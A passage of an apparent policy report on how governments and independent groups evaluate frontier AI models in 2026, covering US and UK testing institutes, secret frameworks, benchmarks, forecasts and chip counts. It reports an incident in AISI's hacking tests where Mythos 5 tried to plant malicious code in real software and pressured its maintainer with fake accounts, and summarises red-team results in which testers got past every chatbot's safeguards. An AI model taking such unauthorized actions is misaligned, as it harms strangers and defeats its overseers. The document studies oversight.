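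ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's.

| | CAISSI (United States) | AISI (United Kingdom) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly budget | $10 million | About $80 million |
| Leadership in autumn 2026 | Acting director, who also heads NIST | A director of its own |
| Access before release | Voluntary agreements with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI | Voluntary, but the US government can obstruct it |
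| Power to require a test | No | No |
| Public reports | Paused in June, apart from some on Chinese models | Continuing, including reports on its own incident |

CAISI's entire budget would cover the computing for about 25 investigations a year like METR's at OpenAI, which used $400,000 of credits, leaving nothing for staff. The American government as a whole can do more than this suggests, because other agencies have their own experts. For example, the National Institutes of Health is involved in TRAINS, a federal task force on AI testing.

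Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). Universities cannot match the pay, and presumably government testers can't either. CAISI has also struggled to keep its leaders. A new director lasted only days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months.

Hatheway argues that voluntary agreements keep CAISSI from being independent, and points out that it calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. A tester that needs companies' goodwill, as METR does, has a reason to be gentle with them. But the American government can apply pressure in other ways. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company disabled access to both, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic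 to shut down latest AI models* (2026). Two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its new models, and the news report *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* commented that cooperation no longer seemed very voluntary.

A developer that has seen a government issue an export order will probably agree to a voluntary test. However, such an order only restricts who can use a model and doesn't measure how dangerous the model is. A government that issues one without good tests may be relying on the developer's figures to justify it.

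### What early access lets a government measure

Testing before release gives a government time to act before anyone can misuse a model. It can also give testers a version that the public never gets. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to supply CAISSI with models that had limited guardrails or none, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *US to evaluate upcoming models*. Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar terms in 2024.

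Suppose government testers ask Heron, the invented model, 100 questions about making a dangerous chemical. With its filters on, Heron refuses 85 questions and answers 12 of the other 15 correctly. Without filters, it answers 70 of the 100 correctly. Testers who had only the public version would know about the 12 correct answers, but not that a criminal who got past the filters could get 70. With both versions, testers can measure Heron's ability and its safeguards separately. Most companies failed to do this in the reports that Bowen and colleagues examined.

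Britain's access dates from a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where companies agreed that governments should test models before release. In an early progress report, AISI said its misuse tests would focus on chemical and biological abilities and on hacking. Government testers can draw on secret knowledge in these fields, an advantage that AISI stressed again in October 2024. For example, a chemist who has read classified files on past weapons programmes may recognise that an answer contains the step that usually defeats amateurs, while a private tester might mark it as correct without seeing why it matters.

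To test hacking ability, the institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into. They test whether a model can carry out a long attack from start to finish, which separate questions cannot do. But the ranges are becoming too easy. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra models beat the institute's hardest range. Testers can still use it to compare how often models succeed and at what cost, but they can no longer use it to find the hardest network these models could break into.

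The institute doesn't always say which model a result belongs to. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, written before the Mythos tests, counted only two detailed evaluations of named models. In a separate exercise, the institute had tested 22 anonymous models with 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards or get them to do something illicit. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) produced harmful behaviour, and testers found ways past every model's safeguards. These results are good evidence that safeguards were weak across the industry, but an official deciding whether to buy one company's model could not use them to tell whether it was among the best or worst of the 22.

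### CAISSI pauses its public reports

American policy on AI testing changed quickly in spring 2026. The Trump administration had earlier scrapped AI security reviews that it considered too burdensome. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the White House began to reconsider after Anthropic said Mythos was too dangerous to release. On 5 May, CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI had also updated its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI now had access to models from five large developers, but it had not explained what standards it would test them against.

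On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the cybersecurity risks of advanced models. Brennan Center (2026) described it as an attempt to reconcile the administration's dislike of regulation with the evident risks to national security. One week later *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

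On 30 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked two White House officials to let the centre publish again (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In his *CAISI Letter* (2026), Budd praised the centre for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones. By August, others in Congress were also asking about the missing reports. OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, had also urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

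ABC News slightly overstated the case when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. NIST's website lists assessments of two open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai. The models came out on 16 June and 14 August, so both assessments appeared after the reported pause. The site also lists guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing. The pause therefore seems to have mainly affected reports on American models.

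Publishing reports only on foreign models can mislead readers even if every report is accurate. Suppose CAISI tests five Chinese models and five American ones and finds serious weaknesses in three of each. If it publishes only the Chinese results, readers may conclude that American models are safer, although the tests found no difference. CAISI's comparisons include some American models' scores as a baseline for the Chinese ones, but these scores don't replace a report on the American models' own dangers.

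The White House has also become more involved in the centre's daily work. In April, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports a plan in October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in the story carried by ABC News, that the centre's staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office.

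Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. If both happen, the centre may produce better estimates for the president while other people receive less reliable ones. Nobody has shown that the White House has altered a finding, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice if it had, because they can't see the unpublished results.

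### A testing framework that outsiders cannot read

The June order called for a voluntary process in which developers would share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. It also promised that the process would not become a licensing system. OpenAI's executives said later in June that no such process existed yet.

Officials finished the framework by its deadline in early August, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). It covers only cybersecurity, so even a complete set of results would give no information about biological weapons or models that automate AI research. Officials also told companies at a meeting that it covers only closed models, those whose parameters the developer keeps private, according to GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*.

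Leaving out open-weight models makes the framework easier to run, because many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies that would be unlikely to take part. But testing before release is more valuable for open-weight models, at least those made by American companies, than for closed models, which a developer can fix or withdraw after release. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

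TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) said on 5 August that it was unclear whether the White House would ever publish the details of its framework for testing AI models. They were still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 6 October, according to Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026). Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, had sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to hand over key documents.

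If Heron's developer announced that the model had been through the federal process, an official in California or Canada would not know how thoroughly it had been tested. Government hackers might have spent a month on an unfiltered version, or an afternoon on the public one. The official also wouldn't know what result would have caused concern, or whether Heron had produced that result and gone on sale anyway. The announcement might still reassure people, because it appears to have the government's authority.

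Governments have a good reason to keep the exact tasks in such a framework secret. Developers who know them can train a model to pass, and a list of the targets used could help attackers. But publishing which abilities the government tests, how long it has to test them, whether the filters are on and what happens after a bad result would reveal much less, so the security argument for withholding the whole framework is weaker.

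### Test questions that models have not seen

Models learn from huge amounts of text, which may include the questions and answers of public tests. Suppose a model can solve half the problems in some field, and it takes a test of 200 questions after memorising the answers to 60 of them during training. It gets those 60 right, along with half the other 140, and scores 65%, when it would score about 50% on questions it had never seen.

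An overseer could rank models in the wrong order even if it ran every test correctly. When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, with others in April, it used nine well-known public benchmarks and only one internal test, which asked models to rewrite command-line tools in a different programming language. If one developer's training data contained more of the public questions than another's, the ranking would favour that developer's model.

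NIST has started building tests that developers can't prepare their models for. In July it introduced the AI Technology Evaluation, which uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Because the questions are unpublished, the results are closer to an independent estimate.

CAISSI has also worked with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for governments and businesses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that their first product, DualChem, has 600 expert-selected chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale is keeping the data private. It tested about 30 leading models, which answered roughly half of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%.

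Scale also compared the models' ratings of how dangerous each question was with experts' ratings, and found large differences. Even when a model rated a question as potentially dangerous, it usually answered. The company expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. These results are useful to an overseer because a developer might cite a model's ability to identify dangerous questions as evidence of good safeguards.

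Private questions are harder for outsiders to check. If the answer key were wrong for 40 of the 600 questions, other researchers would probably find the mistakes in a public test but might never find them in a private one. The questions can also leak. To test a closed model, a government often has to send its questions to the developer's computers, where the developer could in principle record them. The government can avoid this with an open-weight model by running it on its own machines. For closed models, it needs either a firm agreement about what the developer may keep or a supply of new questions.

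### Britain's testers pause their own work

In July 2026, AISI discovered the incident, described earlier, in its own hacking tests. It had allowed internet access in the tests because a real attacker would have it. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the 19 actions involved agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into software that other people used. It submitted the code to the software's maintainer, then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) found that this caused no real harm but still called it a serious incident.

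The institute reported the incident in August and paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes the institute promised to make before restarting those tests: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring of tests while they run, and a review of how it designs tests and their surroundings. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped. By 1 October the institute had finished the first phase and could resume most of its testing.

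The pause was reasonable, since a government can't credibly criticise developers for letting models attack strangers while its own tests do the same. But the new limits may make results less realistic. A model without internet access can't look up a recently published weakness or download a tool, so it may fail at an attack that a criminal could complete with the same model. The model may also recognise a test more easily in a closed environment. The institute will need to allow for both effects when it compares results from before and after August.

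### Britain loses access to American models

While its riskiest tests were paused, the institute also lost access to some of the newest models. Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1, which the company offered only to a group of American organisations. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had examined them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director.

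An American official said that this was the policy for every new frontier model and that the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners got access. That reason has some force if a model might be able to break into those systems. But British systems would be exposed to the same model, and Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute had usually tested models before their release. If the policy was not new, the American government must previously have either finished its reviews early enough for the British to test before release too, or enforced the policy less strictly.

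How much access the institute lost depended on the model. Once Opus 5.5 was on sale, the institute could test the public version like any other customer, though later than planned and with the safeguards on. It could not do the same with Mythos 5.1. METR, a non-profit, had its ten business days with Opus 5.5 before release. So in September 2026 the best-funded government testing body in the world had less access to some leading American models than a non-profit did. Even with full access, the institute could not have run its riskiest hacking tests for most of that month.

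The American government soon reversed course. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relays a report of 11 October that developers could again share models with Britain before release. The OpenAI results in Kovacs's report show that the institute was testing leading models by early December. The interruption was short, but AISI's larger budget could not have prevented it, because a foreign tester needs the consent of both the developer and the developer's government, and either can withdraw it within a week.

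### When only the government knows

Secrecy causes a different kind of failure. CAISSI's estimates may still be excellent, but a bank, a state regulator or an allied government cannot use estimates it never sees. These outsiders may be worse off than if CAISSI did no testing at all, because they may take its silence to mean that it found no serious risks.

Suppose that CAISSI finds a serious weakness in 20 out of every 100 new models and normally publishes a warning about 16 of those 20. Four of the 84 models without a warning also have a serious weakness, so someone who sees no warning about a model can put the chance of one at about 5%. If CAISSI stops publishing warnings, the chance for any model is 20%. Someone who hasn't heard about the pause will still assume 5% and underestimate the risk by a factor of four.

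In this case, outsiders learned of the pause mainly because somebody told a newspaper.

Secrecy can also make the government's own estimate worse. METR found the missing answer in Anthropic's staff survey only because it could examine material that the public had not seen. Federal testers make mistakes too, and fewer people can catch those mistakes when only a few offices see the results.

### The case for withholding an attack on encryption

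Some findings are dangerous to publish. In early December 2026 *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and wanted further work limited to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December, they announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

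The argument for withholding such findings is strong. Encryption protects bank payments, medical records and government messages. Criminals could use a published attack the same day, while replacing a weak system in millions of phones, cash machines and power stations can take years. Spies who had stored encrypted messages could read them immediately, and no later repair would make those messages secret again. Even naming the vulnerable system could help an attacker with a capable AI model find the weakness.

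Keeping a weakness secret protects people only until someone else finds it. Suppose another group has a 30% chance of discovering it each year. After two years, the chance that someone has found it is 51%. The delay is very useful if engineers have spent those two years replacing the weak system, but it achieves little if nobody told them to start. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

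The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. A central bank deciding how urgently to replace its encryption cannot check this claim, so it again has to rely on the developers' guidance. The NSA may be able to check it, but it is not neutral either, because it also collects intelligence by breaking other countries' codes and might benefit if a weakness stayed open.

The central bank at least knows that the companies have found something, and it can ask its own experts which systems would be hardest to replace. Those experts could start work without seeing the attack. CAISSI's pause leaves outsiders with less information, because they don't know whether its unpublished work on American models contains a serious finding.

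## What can be estimated without the developer's cooperation?

Anyone can subscribe to a chatbot, download an open-weight model, buy satellite photographs of a data centre or ask forecasters what they expect. A developer can close a tester's account but can't stop this work by ending an agreement, so an overseer can rely on these methods when other access fails. However, each measures something slightly different from what the overseer wants to know.

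### Testing the products on sale

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, made public in November, reports that each chatbot produced information that could help someone plan a feasible attack in less than 12 hours of testing. The prompts set off the safeguards every time, but GAO staff got past them with common techniques. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The information was not new, but the chatbots turned it into plans in hours instead of weeks or months.

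GAO chose the four most popular products based on usage statistics and randomly assigned each to one of two scenarios, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). The findings therefore apply to the products most people use. Because the tests were covert, the companies could not prepare a safer version for the testers.

Four successes in four tests show that the safeguards on all these products can fail, but not how often they do. Suppose one tester gets past a chatbot's filters on the second attempt, while another needs 200 attempts and loses three accounts. Both would report a success, though the second product is much harder to misuse. GAO also labelled its results A to D instead of naming the products, and tested each product in only one scenario, so an official can't use the results to rank the companies.

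The results were also out of date by the time the public saw them, because Anthropic and OpenAI had released several newer models since the spring. By repeating the same test every few months and recording the number of attempts, an overseer could learn whether safeguards were improving. But without access to an unfiltered version of a model, an overseer often couldn't tell whether the model was weak or its safeguards were strong.

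### Benchmarks that outsiders run

Independent benchmark services run the same tests on every developer's models under the same conditions, which removes many of the set-up differences that made developers' own scores hard to compare. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174.

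That figure is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. One common way to build such an index is to use a statistical model that estimates each task's difficulty and each AI model's ability at the same time. An AI model then gets more credit for solving a task that few others can solve, and AI models that took partly different tests can be placed on the same scale. NIST describes a similar approach to measuring hacking ability.

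The American results for hacking use a scale like the one for ranking chess players. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a 400-point gain as a tenfold increase in the probability of solving a task. On the usual version of this scale, the odds rise tenfold, not the probability. After that gain, a model that had solved half the tasks would solve about 91% of them, and one that had solved 5% would solve about 34%.

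Mistakes in the questions limit what a benchmark can show. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems, and separate analyses suggest that 5 to 10% of them are flawed. If correct answers to the flawed problems are marked wrong, even a perfect model would score only 90 to 95%, so a small increase in score near the top could reflect a large gain in ability or just luck. In October, Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had started an initiative to audit benchmarks.

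Benchmarks also don't measure harm. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed American adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in cyber incidents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, although models had become much better at hacking. A poll could easily miss attacks on companies, and attackers may need time to adopt new tools. Still, an overseer who took higher scores as proof of more harm would have been wrong about these months, at least about harm that ordinary people noticed.

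### Using open-weight models to estimate closed ones

Testers can run an open-weight model on their own machines, remove its safeguards and give it as many attempts as their budget allows. If they also know how far open-weight models trail closed ones, they can estimate what the closed models can do.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the gap between open-weight and frontier models in July 2026. The best open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, released in June. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. On AISI's simulated networks, called cyber ranges, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The gap was therefore 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

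These figures are approximate. Only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level, so reliably solving one more of those eight would raise a model's score at that level by 12.5 percentage points. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

Other estimates are similar. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* put an earlier model, GLM-5, 5.7 months behind. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 6 to 7 months behind on its own hacking index. Epoch's estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range, so the gap may have stopped narrowing, or the two organisations' tests may differ.

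To turn a gap in months into an estimate of ability, an overseer needs to know how fast ability grows. Researchers often measure ability by task length, the time a human expert would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Suppose the best open-weight model has just come out and handles 4-hour hacking tasks, and task length doubles every 4 months. If closed models are 4 months ahead, they should handle tasks of 4 × 2 = 8 hours. If they are 7 months ahead, they should handle tasks of 4 × 2^(7/4), or about 13 hours.

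The 4-month doubling time is only an illustration. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, the most recent published estimate among these sources, gives 5.7 months for models released since 2024 and 9.8 months for the whole period since 2019. Clark writes in *Import AI 452* that the researchers built 291 new tasks for this study and used ten security professionals to calibrate the time estimates. The table shows how much the choice of doubling time matters.

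| Doubling time | Closed models 4 months ahead | Closed models 7 months ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months (illustrative) | 8 hours | 13 hours |
| 5.7 months (since 2024) | 7 hours | 9 hours |
| 9.8 months (since 2019) | 5 hours | 7 hours |

The starting figure may be even less certain than the growth rate. When the researchers let GPT-5.3 Codex retry the tasks it had failed and read and write more text, its task length rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. An overseer who tested the open-weight model with a small text limit could therefore underestimate its task length by a factor of three, before any adjustment for the gap between open and closed models. The overseer also has to add the open-weight model's age to that gap. If the model came out three months ago, closed models are 7 to 10 months ahead of it, and the first row of the table becomes 13 to 23 hours.

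Extrapolating from open-weight models also assumes steady growth. AISI reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen. An official who had extrapolated in March would have underestimated both. AISI also warns that its result doesn't show whether open-weight models will soon make the same jump.

The method fails less obviously when a developer deliberately makes its open-weight model worse at hacking. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed cyberattack material from the model's training. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, so it failed twice as many tasks. Its predecessor had scored 33%.

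Suppose, with invented figures, that such a change reduces an open-weight model's task length from 4 hours to 2. With a 4-month doubling time, the overseer would then estimate that closed models handle tasks of 4 to 7 hours instead of 8 to 13, even though their capabilities had not changed. Removing the material is good for safety, but it makes the model a poor guide to what other companies can build. An overseer can partly guard against this by testing several open-weight models and checking whether one is much weaker at hacking than at ordinary programming. If every leading open-weight developer did what Moonshot did, this check would no longer help much with hacking, and the overseer would have to rely more on the gap in programming.

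Measuring the gap also requires good tests of closed models. When the American and British institutes compared Kimi K3 with American models, they tested the closed models with their system-level safeguards disabled, which outsiders can't do to a public product. Testers without this access would have to use versions that refuse some tasks, which would lower the closed models' scores. The gap would then look smaller than it is, and any estimate based on it would be too low. Overseers who still have this access would benefit from measuring the gap often, because they would have to rely on their last measurement if the access ended.

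Open-weight models are also worth testing for their own sake, since criminals can use them. Bogaart and colleagues report that in a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 hacked six versions of the Firefox browser without human help for about $1,000 each. Epoch AI did not need the developer's permission to run the test. AISI estimated that a long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so even a small agency could afford many repetitions.

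### How accurate have forecasts been?

An overseer can also ask people to predict what models will be able to do. The best recent record comes from a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
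| AI research tasks (RE-Bench) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Programming problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Hacking competitions (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Computer use (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasts for research tasks and mathematics were almost exactly right, though some people answered after OpenAI had announced o3's 24% score in mathematics, so part of that rise had already happened. The forecasters did worst on hacking, the most obviously dangerous ability in the table. Some of them had expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores because those scores would attract scrutiny. The revenue forecast was also far too low, partly because the survey gave people an out-of-date starting figure.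 But even the correct figure and their most optimistic growth rates would have produced only about $19 billion.

The forecasters were less accurate about risk. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for hacking in 2025, 65% for its models' autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' average squared error, for which lower is better, was 0.26, while answering 50% every time would have given 0.25. These results give no reason to trust the forecasts more than a coin toss, though three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill.

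These questions also depended on the developer. A fourth question was whether OpenAI would raise its persuasion rating, but the company removed that category from its framework in April 2025, so nobody could score the answers. An oversight body that wants forecasts it can check should ask about results that it or another outside tester will measure.

Relying on experts doesn't seem to solve the problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined predictions that 169 people made in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. On 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, experts were about as accurate overall as "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. Both groups underestimated AI's progress on three benchmarks, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters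 Think About the Future of AI Research*.

There is still little evidence of how accurate forecasts for 2026 are. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited people to take part in a new survey, but its final results depend on the state of AI at the end of the year. The institute's own expert panel has forecast how METR's measure of task length will change, but nobody has scored those forecasts yet. Simple extrapolation has already been too low once, since Fable 5.2's record was above Epoch AI's trend for earlier reasoning models.

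Most of these misses were underestimates. Of the six forecasts in the table, only the one for programming was too high. An overseer who uses forecasts of dangerous abilities should therefore allow more room for error above the median than below it, at least until the forecasting record improves. Averaging more forecasts would not remove this shared error.

### Counting chips and data centres

Developers need enormous numbers of chips to train and run their models, and those chips need buildings, electricity and cooling. Epoch AI finds large data centres through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. An AI data centre looks like a warehouse from above, but it also has cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation.

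Epoch AI's researchers count a data center's cooling units and estimate how much heat they can remove from the number and size of their fans. Nearly all the power chips use turns into heat, so the researchers can infer roughly how much power the computers can draw. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit document implied.

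The next step is to estimate the number of chips. Suppose a site can supply 174 megawatts to its computers and each AI chip draws 1 kilowatt. Epoch AI multiplies the chip's power by about 1.74 to allow for other equipment, which gives 100,000 chips. It expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so the site could easily have from 71,000 to 140,000 chips. Uncertainty about the type of chip would widen this range.

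Errors can be larger when researchers misread an image. Epoch AI mistook one type of cooling equipment for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and first calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. It therefore compares several kinds of evidence where it can. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

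Many sites are still missing from the database. Epoch AI estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power on 3 December 2026, but the true share could plausibly be between 30% and 79%. The database is best for the largest American sites. For small data centres and sites in other countries, an overseer should not take a missing entry as evidence that no site exists.

A second method is to estimate how many chips each company has sold. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI divides the reported revenue from AI chips among the different chip models, then divides each model's share by its estimated price. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia had sold 2.54 million Blackwell-generation chips by October 2025, about 15% below the 3 million that Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% intervals for most figures, typically from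 about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate.

This evidence comes mainly from chip makers' accounts, not from the AI developers an overseer wants to assess. That makes it much closer to an independent estimate than a system card, although Google and Amazon both design chips and develop AI.

By January 2026, the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, which were leading chips in 2023 and 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. There is some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant.

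Counting chips by their raw speed can understate how much work they do. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a year in which raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. An overseer estimating how many agents companies could run would have needed the 4.6-fold figure.

Neither figure shows how capable a model is. Two developers with the same chips can get very different results if one has better training methods, and a company may use most of a data centre to serve customers. Satellite images also don't show who is using the chips. Developers often rent computing power from companies such as Amazon and Oracle, and the details of these deals are often secret. Chip counts are therefore most useful for setting upper limits on what a developer could train. A developer without access to a large cluster probably can't train a leading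 model from scratch. A sudden expansion is a good reason to ask what the new chips are for.

### Models that only the developer uses

Outsiders know least about models that developers use internally and have not released, such as Anthropic's Model 2. METR has examined some internal models, but only with the companies' permission.

The closest outside evidence is how much computing power a developer uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a database that estimates how much each leading developer uses for research, training and running models. A developer that moved most of its chips from serving customers to research might be preparing something important, or relying heavily on a model that the public hasn't seen. Epoch AI also found that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at what customers would pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. That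 suggests a rapid change in how they work, but it doesn't show whether the agents had become more capable or the staff had simply started more of them.

To estimate an internal model's ability from public models, an overseer would need to know how far the internal model is ahead of them. Suppose that closed public models handle tasks of 8 to 13 hours, as in the earlier example, and that ability doubles every 4 months, the same illustrative rate. The best internal model should then handle tasks of about 13 to 23 hours if it is three months ahead, or 23 to 38 hours if it is six months ahead. Outsiders usually learn the true lead only afterwards, if at all. For example, Anthropic's incident reports revealed that an early version of Opus 4.6 was already running in January, before its February release, but this gives only a minimum for the lead.

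Longer delays before release would make the problem worse. If every leading developer stopped releasing stronger models for a year but kept improving them internally at the same pace, the best internal models would handle tasks eight times as long as at the start. Public tests and benchmarks would show no progress because the public models would not change. Open-weight models would probably catch up with the public closed models within that year, closing the measured gap. An overseer could easily conclude that the leading companies had lost their lead, even though their internal models were still ahead.

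## What should an oversight body have in place before self-reports fail?

An overseer needs a legal right to examine an unreleased model, or the evidence behind its developer's claims, so that its assessment doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill. As of December 2026, the European Commission has such powers, though lawyers disagree about how far those powers extend. American states can fine a developer that fails to report, but they have no right to test its models.

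### The powers that exist

| | What developers must report | Power to test or demand data | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, risk summaries, serious incidents within 15 days | None | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, but incidents within 72 hours | No testing, but the state can add reporting duties | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Starts 1 January 2027 |
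| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | Similar, plus a yearly independent audit | The auditor gets access to the necessary material | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Starts 1 January 2027, audits a year later |
| EU AI Act | The most advanced models, their risks, serious incidents | Both | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
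| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing | Only if the developer agrees | None | Voluntary |

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) places its heaviest duties on companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify any significant change within 30 days. When they release a model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the danger of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

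Developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office should therefore learn something about models like Anthropic's Model 2, but developers write the summaries themselves, and the office cannot demand the data behind them.

California's incident-reporting rules would have caught little of what happened in 2026. Developers have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so a report on a January break-in that Anthropic found in August would not have been late until September. Most of the law's definitions of a "critical safety incident" also require death or injury, which nobody has reported from the break-ins. The break-ins would probably count only if a model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher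 risk of catastrophe.

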